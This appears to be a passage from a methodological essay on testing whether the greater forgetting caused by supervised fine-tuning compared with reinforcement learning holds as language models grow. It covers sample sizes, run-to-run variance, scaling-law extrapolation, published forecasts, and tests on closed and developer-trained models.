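The last column applies when the group compares forgetting in a small model with forgetting in a large one. Its numbers are twice as large because the change in each model's score has its own random error. Comparing SFT with reinforcement learning at one model size takes fewer questions because the original model's score cancels out, so the group can compare the two trained versions directly. For that comparison, 8,600 questions are enough if the versions differ on 10% of them.

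These figures assume the questions are independent. Questions about the same passage are not, because a model that misreads the passage may get them all wrong. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) describes a reading test with 9,622 questions on 588 passages. The correct standard error of a model's score was about three times the one calculated by assuming independence, so the test was as informative as roughly 1,000 independent questions.

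Asking each question several times also helps, because a model's answers vary. In an example where difficulty is spread evenly, Miller calculates that two answers per question reduce the variance of a score by a third and four reduce it by half. Further answers can bring the total reduction to at most two thirds, because the remaining variance comes from the choice of questions. Miller advises against lowering the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, to reduce the variation, because this changes the behaviour under study.

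Adding test questions can't remove the variation between training runs. When Joshi and colleagues repeated their 7-billion-parameter runs three times, the standard deviation of forgetting on chemistry was 0.3 points for SFT and 0.2 for self-distillation. On the bar exam, it was 1.7 for SFT and 0.6 for self-distillation. At those values, showing that the two methods differ by less than 1 point would take 2 runs of each on chemistry and 28 of each on the bar exam, even with unlimited questions. With a margin of 2 points, the bar exam would take 7 runs of each. A standard deviation estimated from three runs is very rough, and reinforcement learning may vary more than self-distillation, so the group should plan for more runs than this.

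### Extrapolating the trend

Suppose forgetting falls as model size to the power −0.1. Going from 13 billion parameters, the upper limit for small models, to a trillion would multiply it by

(1,000 / 13)^(−0.1) ≈ 0.65

If a 13-billion-parameter model lost 4 points with SFT, a trillion-parameter model would lose 2.6. The exponent could be anywhere from 0.05 to 0.15, so the larger model's loss could be anywhere from 80% to 52% of the smaller model's, or 3.2 to 2.1 points.

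Most groups couldn't estimate the exponent that precisely. Suppose a group measures forgetting at 1 billion and 13 billion parameters, each time with a standard error of half a point, and finds losses of 5.2 and 4.0 points. The 95% interval for the exponent would run from −0.02 to 0.22, so the group couldn't be sure that forgetting falls with size. The loss at a trillion parameters could be anywhere from 0.38 to 1.09 times the loss at 13 billion. Narrowing the exponent to between 0.05 and 0.15 would take standard errors of about 0.2 points, which would require roughly 25,000 questions per model and many repeated runs.

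The forecast also depends on whether size means total or active parameters. If only active parameters matter and the trillion-parameter model has 37 billion of them, an exponent of 0.1 gives a factor of 0.90 instead of 0.65. The group should publish both forecasts.

The forecast also depends on the shape of the curve. If 1 of the 4 points lost at 13 billion parameters doesn't depend on size, like the constant in Bethune and colleagues' formula, the forecast for the large model rises from 2.6 to 2.9 points. A power law also can't describe a model that forgot nothing or improved, as some well-tuned SFT runs did. Fitting the trend to the loss on old text would be easier, but loss predicts less reliably which abilities survive.

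For the SFT finding, the gap between SFT and reinforcement learning matters more than the amount of forgetting either method causes. Suppose that at 13 billion parameters SFT lowers the score by 4 points and reinforcement learning lowers it by 2. If both losses shrink by the same factor in a larger model, the gap might fall from 2 points to 1.3. SFT would still cause more forgetting, but detecting the smaller gap would take more than twice as many questions. If instead the loss from SFT falls with model size with an exponent of 0.15, and the loss from reinforcement learning with an exponent of 0.05, the gap shrinks to about half a point. Small uncertainties in the two trends could therefore affect whether the gap still matters in a large model.

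### Publishing the forecast

The group should publish a dated forecast somewhere that doesn't allow later edits. The forecast should specify the models, the tuning procedure, the rule for matching gains, the tests, the margin, and the expected gap with an interval.

The interval has to be wider than the one standard software calculates. *Conformalized Scaling Laws* (Bukkapatnam and Karuturi) reports a simulation in which ordinary 95% intervals contained the true results only 61% of the time for models beyond the fitted range. The paper proposes conformal prediction, which sets the interval's width using the formula's errors on held-out models, meaning models that weren't used to fit it. A 90% conformal interval needs at least nine held-out models, and its guarantee holds only if the new model is comparable to them. Researchers with three small models can't meet either condition. They could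 instead fit several plausible curves, with and without a constant and with both definitions of size, and publish an interval that covers all the curves' forecasts.

A few teams have already made public forecasts about pretraining. Marin's *About Delphi* describes one that predicted the final loss of a 25-billion-parameter model within 0.2%, using smaller models and 300 times less compute than the run itself. Liang's *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run* (2026) reports that the same team forecast a loss of 2.252 for a mixture-of-experts model with 129 billion parameters, and that the finished model had a lower loss. This is still a forecast error, and readers can judge whether it is serious only if an interval was published beforehand.

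*Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024) forecast models' abilities. The researchers published their curves in May and checked them four months later against 20 newer models, including one with 405 billion parameters. The forecasts were accurate for several tasks on which large models had seemed to improve suddenly. But each forecast used a new model's scores on standard benchmarks to predict its score on another task, so it required access to the finished model.

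The group should also publish a simpler forecast, that the ranking from the 9-billion-parameter model will hold. If extrapolating a trend is no more accurate than this forecast, as Magnusson and colleagues found for pretraining data, future groups can skip the extrapolation.

### Running the large models and scoring the forecast

The group then trains the large models, tuning them by the published procedure with only the questions set aside for tuning. It should score the final versions once on the reserved questions. If it kept adding runs until the result matched the forecast, the experiment would no longer test the forecast. At the Tinker prices quoted earlier, 30 runs of 30 million tokens each on Qwen3.5-397B would cost about $6,000, plus the cost of generating answers for testing and reinforcement learning.

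*Signal and Noise* (2025) uses two scores for predictions from small models. Decision accuracy is the share of comparisons in which the small models' results predicted the right winner, and it suits claims about ranking. Prediction error is the distance between the forecast and the result, and it suits claims about the size of an effect. With one task and three large models, coin tosses would get all three rankings right one time in eight. With three tasks there would be nine comparisons, and the chance of getting at least eight right by luck would be about 2% if the comparisons were independent, though results from the same model won't be entirely independent.

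If SFT forgets more in every large model by more than the margin, the group will have shown that this ranking transfers for these tasks, with LoRA and careful tuning. That would be good evidence that the ranking holds for other large open models, and weaker evidence that it holds for closed ones. If the methods turn out to be practically equal, teams could use SFT on large models without causing more forgetting. But the group couldn't attribute the change from the small-model results to size alone, since the large models also differ in architecture and tokens per parameter. If the ranking failed in one family and held in another, that would suggest that something other than size was responsible.

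### The same test on a closed model

The group could repeat the comparison on a Gemini model while Google still offers both SFT and reinforcement learning for it. It would use the same questions, try several learning rate multipliers for each method where the service allows it, and keep the model's thinking level at the lowest setting. It should run the null test on the original model at the start and again at the end, in case Google changes the service in between, and save every answer.

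The group can't place Gemini on a trend by size without a parameter count, but it could use benchmark scores instead. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* used a trend fitted to weaker models to predict GPT-4's performance on multi-step tasks from its standard benchmark scores. The group would plot the forgetting gap against benchmark scores for its open models, then use the trend to forecast Gemini's gap from its scores. It is unclear whether benchmark scores predict forgetting as well as they predict other abilities.

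A positive result would show Google's customers that SFT makes a model lose more of its earlier ability than reinforcement learning does for the same gain. It would also make large open models more credible as stand-ins for closed ones. A negative result would be just as useful to those customers, but it would be weak evidence about the effect of model size, because Google's training method or the model's earlier training could have caused it.

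### A test by a developer

A developer could run a much better version of this test by training a series of models with the same recipe, from under a billion parameters to its largest, and keeping tokens per parameter constant. It could also update all the weights and use its own pretraining data for replay. It wouldn't have to reveal the models' sizes, because a power-law forecast depends only on their ratio. With an exponent of 0.1, any 77-fold increase in size multiplies the predicted value by 0.65.

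Before the test starts, the developer should commit to publishing the result, because outsiders would have less reason to trust it if the developer could withhold an unwelcome one. For the same reason, an outside group should make the forecast from the small models. The developer should also release a record of which answers changed, even if the questions have to stay private.

A positive result would be the strongest available evidence that the ranking holds for a frontier model, though another developer's recipe could still give a different result. A negative result would show that a frontier developer could choose the wrong method by relying on small models. Because the recipe stayed the same, size would be the most likely cause of the difference, and the intermediate models would show where the ranking began to change.

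### Looking for a large-model finding in small models

The reverse test checks whether a result from a very large model also appears in small ones. In OpenAI's InstructGPT experiments, the 175-billion-parameter model's scores on reading and translation tests fell more after reinforcement learning from human feedback than after supervised fine-tuning alone. A group could repeat both stages on models below 13 billion parameters, with the settings tuned for retention, and see whether the same difference appears. Almost any university could afford this test because it doesn't require a large model.

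A positive result would show that the effect doesn't require a very large model, so researchers could study its cause with much less compute. It would not show that they would have found the effect using small models alone. The group should fix the number of attempts in advance, because otherwise it could keep adjusting the training until the effect appeared.

A negative result would suggest that research on small models can miss the effect, but only if the tests could have detected it. Effects are often weaker in small models. Kaplan cites work by Chua and colleagues in which harmful medical advice affected an 8-billion-parameter model much less than a 32-billion-parameter one. Detecting an effect half as large takes four times as many questions. The choice of training data can also cause a negative result, as the experiments with insecure code and harmful advice showed.

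Researchers could estimate how much small-model research misses by running the reverse test on many large-model findings and measuring the share they can reproduce. The forward test can't provide this estimate because it starts only from effects that small models already show.
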